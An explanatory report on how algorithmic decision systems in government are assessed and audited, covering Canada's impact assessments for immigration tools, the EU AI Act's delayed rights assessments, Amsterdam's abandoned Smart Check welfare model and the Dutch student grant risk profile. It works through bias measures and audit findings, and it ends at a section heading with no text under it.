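But outsiders can check very little of this. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a longer written answer. The department reports that it has documented its bias tests, its data checks and the occasions when staff overrule the system, but repeatedly notes that these records are not public. It does not explain in detail which facts about an applicant the software considers, or how the sorting affects the outcome. The assessment could still help an immigration lawyer whose client was refused a visa. The lawyer would learn that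 the system exists and that the department is on record as saying that an officer made the refusal. To test that claim, the lawyer would need the unpublished records.

The peer review was more informative. Experts at the National Research Council, a federal research body, identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. They described how Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had trained and tested it, and praised the approach as "excellent, simple and clear". But they did the review in 2018, before the directive existed, and the department acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* of the system that the review does not cover everything the directive deals with. Another federal body, Shared Services Canada, reviewed a related system that sorts applications to extend a visit, and the department published an executive summary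 with that system's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. Both reviewers came from outside the immigration department but within the federal government.

Das and colleagues then looked at 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Only about 5 percent fell into groups of posts specifically about visitor visas. In these, applicants compared waiting times and tried to guess why officers had refused them. One applicant was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth. She probably would not have considered a refusal or a long delay a moderate impact.

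Posts on Reddit point to a weakness in the department's reasoning. Software that refuses nobody may still leave some applicants waiting longer than those it approves quickly, and an assessor who counts only refusals would miss this. The posts are not a fair sample of applicants, however, and they cannot show that the software caused any particular delay.

### Whether an assessment changes anything

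The reviewers of the visa system recommended that the department experiment with more complex models, including neural networks. The department did not follow this advice and kept its decision trees, on the grounds that they were easier to explain. This may well have been the right choice.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether other assessments have stopped or changed a system. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, and to publish the second version as the final result. If a team dropped an intrusive source of data because of the first round, the public would see only an assessment of the improved system. If it abandoned the project, there might be nothing to publish. These may be the most valuable effects of the process, but nobody can count them unless departments also publish their first versions.

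The directive ties a department's duties to the impact level of its system. A department with a Level II system has to post a notice and find a reviewer, and it might otherwise have done neither. These requirements change procedure, but they are not evidence that decisions became fairer.

### How many departments comply

Departments had published five assessments when Treasury Board officials wrote their third review of the directive, in about 2022. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 by August 2024. Departments have published at least three more since then, so the total is at least 25 if they have withdrawn none.

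The Open Government Portal, the federal website where departments publish these documents, gives a release date for each entry. The table below shows a sample of 14 entries, which gives some idea of who publishes.

| Department or agency | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Federal police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
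| Public Health Agency | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treasury Board Secretariat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Public Services and Procurement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Border Services Agency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **4** | **2** | **6** | **1** |

The assessments on the Open Government Portal cover a wide range of systems. The police entries are for a tool that sorts images of child sexual abuse and another that transcribes speech. The Secretariat assessed its own pilot of a staffing tool called Knockri, and the 2025 entry is for facial recognition in the passport programme.

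The share of systems with an assessment can't be fairly calculated, because nobody has published the number of systems that fall under the directive. Dividing 25 by the 409 systems in Canada's AI register gives 6 percent, but the register and the directive cover different things. Many registered systems help staff with tasks that don't decide anyone's case, so they need no assessment. The register also includes systems that the Government of Canada no longer uses, and others that may date from before April 2020. The directive, meanwhile, covers simple rules that don't count as AI and so may not be in the register. Before the register opened, a Treasury Board official said that there was no "full and complete list" of the government's AI, according to a Canadian Press report carried by Global News (2025).

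*Uses of technology across the department*, published by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, lists the department's tools and whether each has been assessed. The department has completed assessments for eight of the nine tools that automate part of a decision. The ninth handles electronic travel authorisations, the permits that many visa-exempt visitors need to fly to Canada. It is one of the most fully automated tools on the list and can approve some applicants with no officer involved. It is lawfully exempt from assessment, and has none, because the department developed it before assessments became compulsory.

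The department's treatment of its sorting tools is more doubtful. It marks the assessment as "not required" for four of them, including those for study permits and seasonal farm workers, because in its view they neither make nor recommend a decision. Officers wrote the rules for all four. The Secretariat's guide to the directive's scope exempts sorting by rules defined in law, such as those on age or province, but lists rules based on officials' judgment as a sign that a system may be covered. Some of the four tools may also be old enough to be exempt. Still, the department itself decided that the assessments were not required, and study permit applicants have none to read.

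Another tool gathers the details of an application into one spreadsheet for officers. This matches the description of Chinook, the software missing from the AI register. Das and colleagues report that the department has used Chinook since 2018. The department lists the tool's assessment as "in progress". The tool may be exempt because of its age, but under the guide, the directive covers summarising a client's information for an officer. The department's list gives no assessment status for another tool, which uses advanced analytics to improve fraud detection.

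Scassa put the general position drily when she wrote that these assessments are meant to be available on the portal "(and some are)".

### The Treasury Board's own reviews

Bitar, Hall and Deshaies reported in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. They offered several explanations for the low number of assessments: the directive covered only new systems, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and many institutions might not have known about the directive.

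They also found faults in the rules. The directive did not protect federal employees, although the government had used automated tools in its own hiring. It required a "meaningful explanation" of decisions without defining the term. It set no deadline for publishing an assessment, so a department could wait until well after it launched a system. The Secretariat had to review the directive every six months, which left the small team in charge with less time to help departments follow it. The first set of amendments had taken more than 18 months to finalise.

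The government adopted many of their proposals in April 2023. It extended the directive to decisions about employees, required publication before launch and moved the reviews to every two years. During the consultation, outside groups had also asked for stronger oversight, for assessments that were better and easier to find, and for officials to examine whether the existing requirements worked, according to a summary by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

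Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. Departments would also have to record complaints and each time staff overrule the software, and use these records to correct problems. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would bring in the Auditor General and other officers of Parliament, but drop the duty to release government-owned source code.

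The government seems to have adopted at least part of this. The May 2026 guide to the questionnaire refers to an approval step and a second reporting duty that are not in the 2023 text. The Secretariat has lacked a record of which departments say they comply, and signed summaries would provide one. But the official responsible for the system would sign them. To verify compliance, someone else would have to compare the answers in a sample of assessments with the software.

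### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

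The European assessment has no score. The Act itself lists the high-risk uses, so an agency cannot reduce its duties by giving better answers to the questionnaire. At an earlier stage, however, a supplier can make its own judgment and argue that its product poses no significant risk even though it is on the list. Article 27 also does not require a peer review.

A Canadian department publishes its answers in full, while a European one sends them to a national regulator. European public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database, but the summary for software like Canada's visa tool would go in the section closed to the public. However, the European regulator automatically receives every assessment and has legal powers to act on it.

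The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it, along with other rules for high-risk systems. The postponement followed sustained industry pressure and doubts that official guidance would be ready, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For the uses listed in the Act, the new date is 2 December 2027.

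Europe therefore has no compliance record to compare with Canada's. Its experience with the older data protection impact assessment is not encouraging, since the Dutch probation service lacked assessments that EU law already required.

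## Amsterdam's Smart Check welfare algorithm

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a machine-learning model, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city carried out impact assessments, tested the model for bias and got outside advice. It tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November. Journalists later obtained enough of the model and its results to check much of the city's work.

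Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and can pass doubtful ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or turn up at their homes. Payments can be delayed during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city, acknowledged that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

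The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents debt collection. Officials knew such projects could go badly. Amsterdam had once used a crude scorecard that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors, and the childcare benefits scandal brought down the national government in 2021.

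### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate contribution for each characteristic of a case and adds the contributions together. In its simplest form:

total = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here x₁ might be the applicant's assets, and f₁ a curve learned from past cases that gives the points to add or subtract for each level of assets. The model converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. Because each factor adds or subtracts its points separately, staff can see which factors raised a score, which is much harder with a neural network.

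The 15 characteristics included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One enforcement employee then checked whether it needed investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the final decision.

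The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who runs a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could rate that group as more suspicious.

*Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), the Bits of Freedom study of ten municipalities, reports that staff saw only a yes or no and the factors behind it, because the designers feared that a score would sway their judgment. The city's own evaluation found that caseworkers did not use the factors to guide their investigations. This was disappointing, since the city had chosen this kind of model largely because people could understand it.

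### Who advised the city

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. Bagchi found the legal reasoning in the privacy assessment thin. The city relied on a general duty in welfare law to investigate whether benefits are lawful, and conceded that the law describes this duty only in outline. According to the documents, 95 percent of applications were unclear or incomplete. Bagchi asks why the city did not deal with that problem first. A clearer form might have prevented many of the errors that Smart Check was supposed to find.

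The Participation Council, the city's clients' council, took a very different view from Deloitte. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It also argued that processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The 3 percent figure is plausible, since caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent of people and most investigations found nothing.

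The city removed year of birth and some other variables and continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), based on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, suggests another explanation. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people to accept AI decisions about benefits, and non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. Amsterdam's officials may have misjudged the council in the same way.

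None of these advisers could stop the project. Members of the elected city council might have tried, but they learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. The bias tests had more force than the advice because the team knew the city would cancel Smart Check if they found bias they could not correct.

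### A worked example of unequal errors

To test for bias, the city first had to choose a definition of it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error percentages for the first version of the model. Applied to 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, they produce these numbers:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
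| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |

There are at least three reasonable ways to compare the mistakes. One is the false discovery rate, which the Dutch data protection authority applied to parking fines; here it is the share of flags that were wrong. The other two are:

false positive share = wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group

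false positive rate = wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 percent worse than Dutch applicants on this measure. They fared 70 percent worse on the false positive rate, which is the risk that someone whose application is in order will be flagged. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are mistaken, was higher for Dutch applicants. The city thought that measure was mainly about the model's efficiency and rejected it for that reason.

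Even if Smart Check had passed the city's test perfectly, the measure the city chose would have left non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong at greater risk of being flagged than their Dutch counterparts. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to exactly 13.7 percent, the model would still have wrongly flagged 137 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, or 34 percent, compared with 26 percent for the Dutch.

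Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model generally can't be fair by all these measures at once. A better model can still make fewer mistakes in every group.

### From the first test to the pilot

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30 percent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

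The analysts also measured the caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the analysts reweighted its training data so that some past cases influenced it more than others. In an invented example, the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 needed investigation, and 100 Western applicants, of whom 50 did. If each of the 60 counts as 0.92 of a case and each of the 50 as 1.1 cases, both groups contribute about 55. Adjusting the remaining cases in the opposite direction brings each group back to a total weight of 100. This makes the model less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

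When the analysts tested the reweighted model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. De Koning saw these results as permission to continue.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that the reweighted model might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postal codes. Such biases would be hard to detect. He also doubted that a city should use past behaviour to predict what its residents would do, a more basic objection that reweighting could not have addressed.

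The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, although accounts of the exact dates differ. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, it increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed one. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

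The model probably produced the extra flags because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city could have reduced the flags by raising the 0.56 threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

openresearch.amsterdam gives a rosier account, in which the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence, because it worked from the pilot's actual counts. But the comparison with caseworkers is shaky. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with, whereas the Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing the same applications.

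On bias, both accounts could be right. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22 percent more often than men, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly 15 percent of the time. A pilot of this size can therefore produce a worrying result without showing whether the model discriminates.

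### How the city came to stop

While the city was evaluating the pilot, Amsterdam's audit office was completing a report on how the city manages its algorithms. According to Bagchi, the office found that the city's executive was not itself making the difficult decisions about whether to use certain algorithms, although these were political choices. Bagchi says this finding arose from the development of Smart Check. The executive accepted all five of the office's recommendations in its reply of 10 October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised to decide on high-risk algorithms itself and to discuss with the city council how far it could rule out bias.

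De Zwart formally recommended ending Smart Check in early November. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that "showed the algorithm contained enormous bias". The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

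It is hard to say how much the audit office or de Zwart contributed to the city's decision. The official reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and its own bias tests would have been enough to raise that doubt.

### Journalists as auditors

In early 2023, before the pilot, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the model's code and documents under public records law. Amsterdam handed them over at once. The city was confident at the time that it had built a fair system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. In an earlier investigation of a Rotterdam welfare model, Lighthouse Reports had spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code, according to its *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. It was eventually able to test that model on anonymised data about residents, as van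 Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) explain.

Lighthouse Reports investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists had several versions of the model, so they could invent an applicant and see how it would score that person. They needed to know what had happened to real applicants to measure the model's mistakes, but European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The journalists therefore wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data, and the officials returned only totals.

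The totals covered the training data, the 2022 test and the pilot, with results from before and after the reweighting. They showed how many people the model had correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly left alone and wrongly left alone, by age, gender, citizenship and parenthood. The journalists used these totals to calculate the different measures of fairness. They confirmed the bias in the first model and found another that the city had missed. The model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the reweighting widened the gap. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

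This is unusually good access for outsiders, but the journalists had to trust the city's totals. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. More worryingly, officials could not recreate their own split of the data into training and test cases. Some figures for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

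The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so they could not show whether de Zwart was right about migrant women. They also could not reveal bias in the city's judgments about which applications needed investigation, and the city admitted those judgments were open to interpretation. If staff were too suspicious of one group, some of the model's mistaken flags for that group would have counted as correct.

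The journalists were much more independent than Deloitte, because the city had not hired them and could not stop them from publishing. They published in June 2025, about a year and a half after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, so their findings did not cause his decision. Knowing that reporters had the code may have made him more cautious, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### What the register still claims

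A resident who looked up Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register would get a much more favourable impression. In the *Researchworthiness* entry, the city claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, country of birth and nationality, and that it is better than staff at judging which applications need investigation.

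These claims fit the results of the tests the city ran before the pilot, and officials probably believed them when they wrote the entry. But the city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after stopping the project. The entry lists September 2023 as the end date but still states that the city will decide after the pilot whether the new method is better. It omits the pilot's results and the reason for stopping.

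### Two readings of the outcome

Smart Check was arguably a success for the safeguards. Amsterdam measured bias before it used the model on real cases, kept measuring during a limited pilot, and stopped when the results were bad. Many agencies have done less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency admitted that it had never audited its model for bias.

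The Participation Council could argue that its March 2022 advice was right. The city then spent another 20 months on the project and ran nearly 1,600 people's applications through a model that proved no better than city staff. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, told the reporters that the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" it had opposed the pilot. According to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check.

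The second reading better explains who had influence. The council's objections changed some variables, but only a failed test and a politician's judgment ended the project. The pilot did not prove the council right about everything. The council had also argued that screening every applicant to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, which would have been just as true of a perfectly fair model. Proportionality was a political question that impact assessments and bias tests could not settle, and the elected city council got to discuss it only after officials had built the model.

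The decision to stop also left the old process in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city was going back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

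## The Dutch student grant checks and their hired auditors

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile in its student grant checks for 11 years without testing whether it affected some ethnic groups more than others. The profile was much simpler than Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city tested for bias before using it on real applicants. After journalists raised the question in 2023, the education ministry hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to examine the checks, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation.

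The checks concerned a grant for students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed it while still living at home. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO gave more than 350,000 students a risk score and selected nearly 25,000 of them for a home visit.

### How DUO chose whom to visit

The profile involved no machine learning, only arithmetic:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

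The scoring tables appear in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, a paper by Algorithm Audit and academic researchers. The education factor was 1.2 for the most basic vocational courses, 1.1 for other vocational courses, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points the closer they lived to their parents and, in general, the younger they were. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some older students, depending on their ages when they left home and when they moved to their current address. The examples below assume no adjustment.

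| Student | Calculation | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, basic vocational course, 500 m from parents | 1.2 × 100 | 120 | Very high (80 or more) |
| Aged 24, other vocational course, 3 km away | 1.1 × 55 | 61 | High (60 to 79) |
| Aged 24, university, 3 km away | 0.8 × 55 | 44 | Medium (40 to 59) |
| Aged 20, university, 30 km away | 0.8 × 25 | 20 | Low (20 to 39) |

The two 24-year-olds differ only in what they study, yet DUO counted one of them as high-risk.

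Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the foundation's report for DUO, traced the criteria to pilots and workshops in 2009 and 2010, where officials relied on experience and common sense. They based the weights on data about 934 students but did not record how they had chosen those students. If investigators had already been concentrating on certain groups, the weights in the profile would have reflected that focus.

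A DUO employee chose which students would get a visit from a list for each region, generally working from the highest score down, but could pick someone lower on the list whose living situation looked unusual. Staff had instructions to look for students registered near their parents, although that distance was already part of the score. The list also showed each student's name. An outside firm then visited the address, and DUO could reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

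### The alarm in 2023

The three criteria had appeared in public letters to parliament and court rulings since 2012. Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau, a news agency for higher education, began questioning DUO in 2021, and the investigative newsroom Investico made a freedom of information request. Together with NOS op 3, part of the public broadcaster, they published their findings in June 2023.

The journalists had surveyed more than 80 lawyers, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Of 376 students the lawyers had helped in disputes with DUO, 367 (97.6 percent) had a migration background. This was alarming but did not prove discrimination, because students who hire a lawyer are a small and unusual part of those DUO checked. The figure also could not show whether the bias came from the profile, the staff, the visits or the decision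 to go to court.

DUO first responded that the algorithm used neither ethnicity nor nationality, as the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. That was true, but a neutral criterion can act as a proxy for a characteristic that nobody entered if the two are closely associated. On average, students with Turkish-Dutch or Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents than students without a migration background do, so a rule about distance affects them more.

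Dijkgraaf immediately stopped the use of the profile and ordered an outside investigation. He later reminded the Tweede Kamer that he had ordered it partly because parliament had asked for one.

### What the auditors could measure at first

PwC studied how the checks came about, how they worked and how they affected students. It did not reassess individual accusations of fraud. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), PwC concluded that the criteria indirectly discriminated against students with ethnic minority roots, and that staff contributed by carrying out more checks in areas with many immigrants.

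PwC had no data on the students' own origins. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that its work relied on surnames and estimates. Evidence about neighbourhoods is weaker than it looks, because a student who rents a room in a district with many immigrants may well have no migration background. Algorithm Audit considered using public statistics by postcode but decided against it for this reason.

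Algorithm Audit first examined whether the profile found abuse, which did not require data on ethnicity. DUO and the government's internal audit service had checked random samples of grant recipients in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how much money was being lost. Algorithm Audit reused those results.

| | 2014 sample | 2017 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 387 | 293 |
| Improper grants | 14 (3.6%) | 11 (3.8%) |
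| Improper grants among high and very high scores | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 2 of 111 (1.8%) |
| Improper grants among everyone else | 7 of 338 (2.1%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |

In 2014 the profile separated riskier students from the rest. The 2017 sample contained only vocational students, because the government had abolished the grant for new students in higher education. In that sample, abuse was slightly less common among students with high scores, though with so few cases this could easily be chance. DUO therefore had no good evidence that the profile worked for the students it was now mainly checking, but it kept using the profile for about six more years.

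Algorithm Audit nevertheless called risk profiling "effective", because 39 percent of DUO's own checks in 2014 had found abuse, about ten times the rate in the random sample. That comparison overstates how well the profile worked, since staff had also used other information to pick the students for those checks. DUO's findings of abuse were not always sound either. Students won one in four of their court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

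The foundation's analysis of the staff's choices was better. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. This is probably because DUO counted distance twice, once in the formula and again in its instructions to staff. An auditor who looked only at the algorithm would have missed this.

In February 2024, eight months after the news reports, Algorithm Audit still could not measure the effect on students with a migration background. DUO held no data on students' migration background, and Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had not yet supplied any.

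### Testing for discrimination without data on ethnicity

Statistics Netherlands has records of where residents and their parents were born. For this study, it linked those records to DUO's and released only totals. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people, so that nobody could look up an individual. A student counted as having a non-European background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

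An invented example shows why totals can be enough. Suppose there are only two kinds of student.

| | Vocational, near parents | University, far from parents |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| With a non-European background | 400 | 300 |
| Profile's result | High risk | Low risk |

The profile marks 400 of the 700 students with a non-European background (57 percent) as high-risk, and 600 of the 3,300 others (18 percent). The auditor can calculate these rates without knowing any individual student's origin, because the profile treats everyone in a column alike. DUO's real profile worked almost the same way. It sorted students into 160 combinations of education, age and distance, and only the adjustment could distinguish between two students in the same combination.

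Staff were less predictable, because they could treat two students in the same column differently. The auditor also needs totals from the later steps to test for that. If staff visited 100 of the vocational students without regard to anything connected with origin, about 40 would have a non-European background. If the statistics office counted 60, the difference could not be due to the three criteria.

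In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, the researchers also tried a method for auditors who cannot get such totals. Their software takes the group of students in which the results vary most, splits it into students with similar characteristics, and keeps the split if one part has at least as high a share of high-risk students as the whole. It repeats this until the groups would become too small. The researchers held back a fifth of the data to check that the differences were real, and then used the official totals to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European background. For 2014, leaving out students whose distance from their parents was unknown, they found three groups:

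| Group | Students | High-risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If the profile had treated everyone within each group alike, it would have marked about 28 percent of students with a non-European background as high-risk, and 18 percent of other students. The real gap was probably wider, because the groups are broad and their highest scorers likely included more students with a non-European background.

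The software's success is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers gave it the same three characteristics that the profile used. It was almost bound to find that the profile marked vocational students who lived near their parents. Only the official totals linked those students to a migration background. Without those totals, an auditor could have identified the group but not known whether discrimination law protected it.

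Algorithm Audit published its analysis of the linked data in May 2024. DUO (2024) acknowledged in a note on the results that the profile had led to an over-representation of students with a non-European background. In *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the minister told parliament that the distortion arose at several steps and seemed even stronger than PwC's work had suggested. Of the students who lodged an objection with DUO, 86 percent had a non-European background. The journalists' figure of 97.6 percent came from a different group and a looser definition, but they had been right about the direction of the distortion.

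Erasmus Magazine reported that even among students with low risk scores, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often than others, so the formula alone cannot have caused the difference. Staff may have reacted to surnames, consciously or not. They also had instructions to look at students who lodged with relatives, and after 2013 DUO exempted student houses from the checks. If students of Dutch origin were more likely to live in such houses, the exemption would have shifted visits towards other students.

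### Who set the terms

Each auditor worked for a body whose conduct was in question. The ministry had overseen the checks and hired PwC to examine them. After PwC reported, the ministry admitted that it and DUO had failed to act on earlier "signals indicating that prejudice was a risk", according to Times Higher Education. If PwC had wanted to please the ministry, it could have put all the blame on DUO.

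DUO had more control over Algorithm Audit's work. The assignment did not cover whether the profile was lawful, whether it was discriminatory in the legal sense, or whether political pressure had played a part. The foundation judged the profile by 2023 standards and explicitly did not try to assign blame. DUO received two drafts, and the foundation worked DUO's comments into the report. Auditors often let a client correct errors this way, but readers cannot tell what changed.

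Algorithm Audit also had a conflict of interest. It had agreed with DUO on an option for a second phase, in which it would judge whether the checks were acceptable, and it recommended that phase in its report as a useful source of guidance. An auditor hoping for more work has a reason to stay on good terms with the client. The later paper had other funding, including a Dutch grant for digital public goods, but in that study Algorithm Audit was testing its own software.

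DUO added some safeguards to its internal investigation, *Intern Onderzoek CUB* (2024). The investigation had an outside director, Cynthia Liem, and a council of reflection. The agency published Liem's own account and the council's reports alongside its findings.

Algorithm Audit had good access to data. It had the formula, the weights and records of almost 300,000 students, which is the third of the four levels of access. But it depended on DUO to extract the records correctly. In February 2024, after Algorithm Audit had published one version of its report, it emerged that DUO's data team had included records from the wrong years, and Algorithm Audit had to redo the analysis.

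Algorithm Audit had weaker access to documents. It worked from about 125 documents that DUO supplied and two workshops with DUO staff, and it acknowledged that it could not tell whether it had seen everything. It found no sign that anyone had warned the agency about bias in the criteria, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's admission about earlier signals. Those signals may have been about something other than the criteria, or they may have been in documents that Algorithm Audit never received.

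Bodies that DUO had not hired went further on the legal question. According to Computable, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the profile was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for the criteria. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* found discrimination by socio-economic status as well as race. The hired auditors concentrated on migration background, so they gave much less attention to vocational students of Dutch origin, whom the education factor also put at a disadvantage.

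### Apology, repayments and damages

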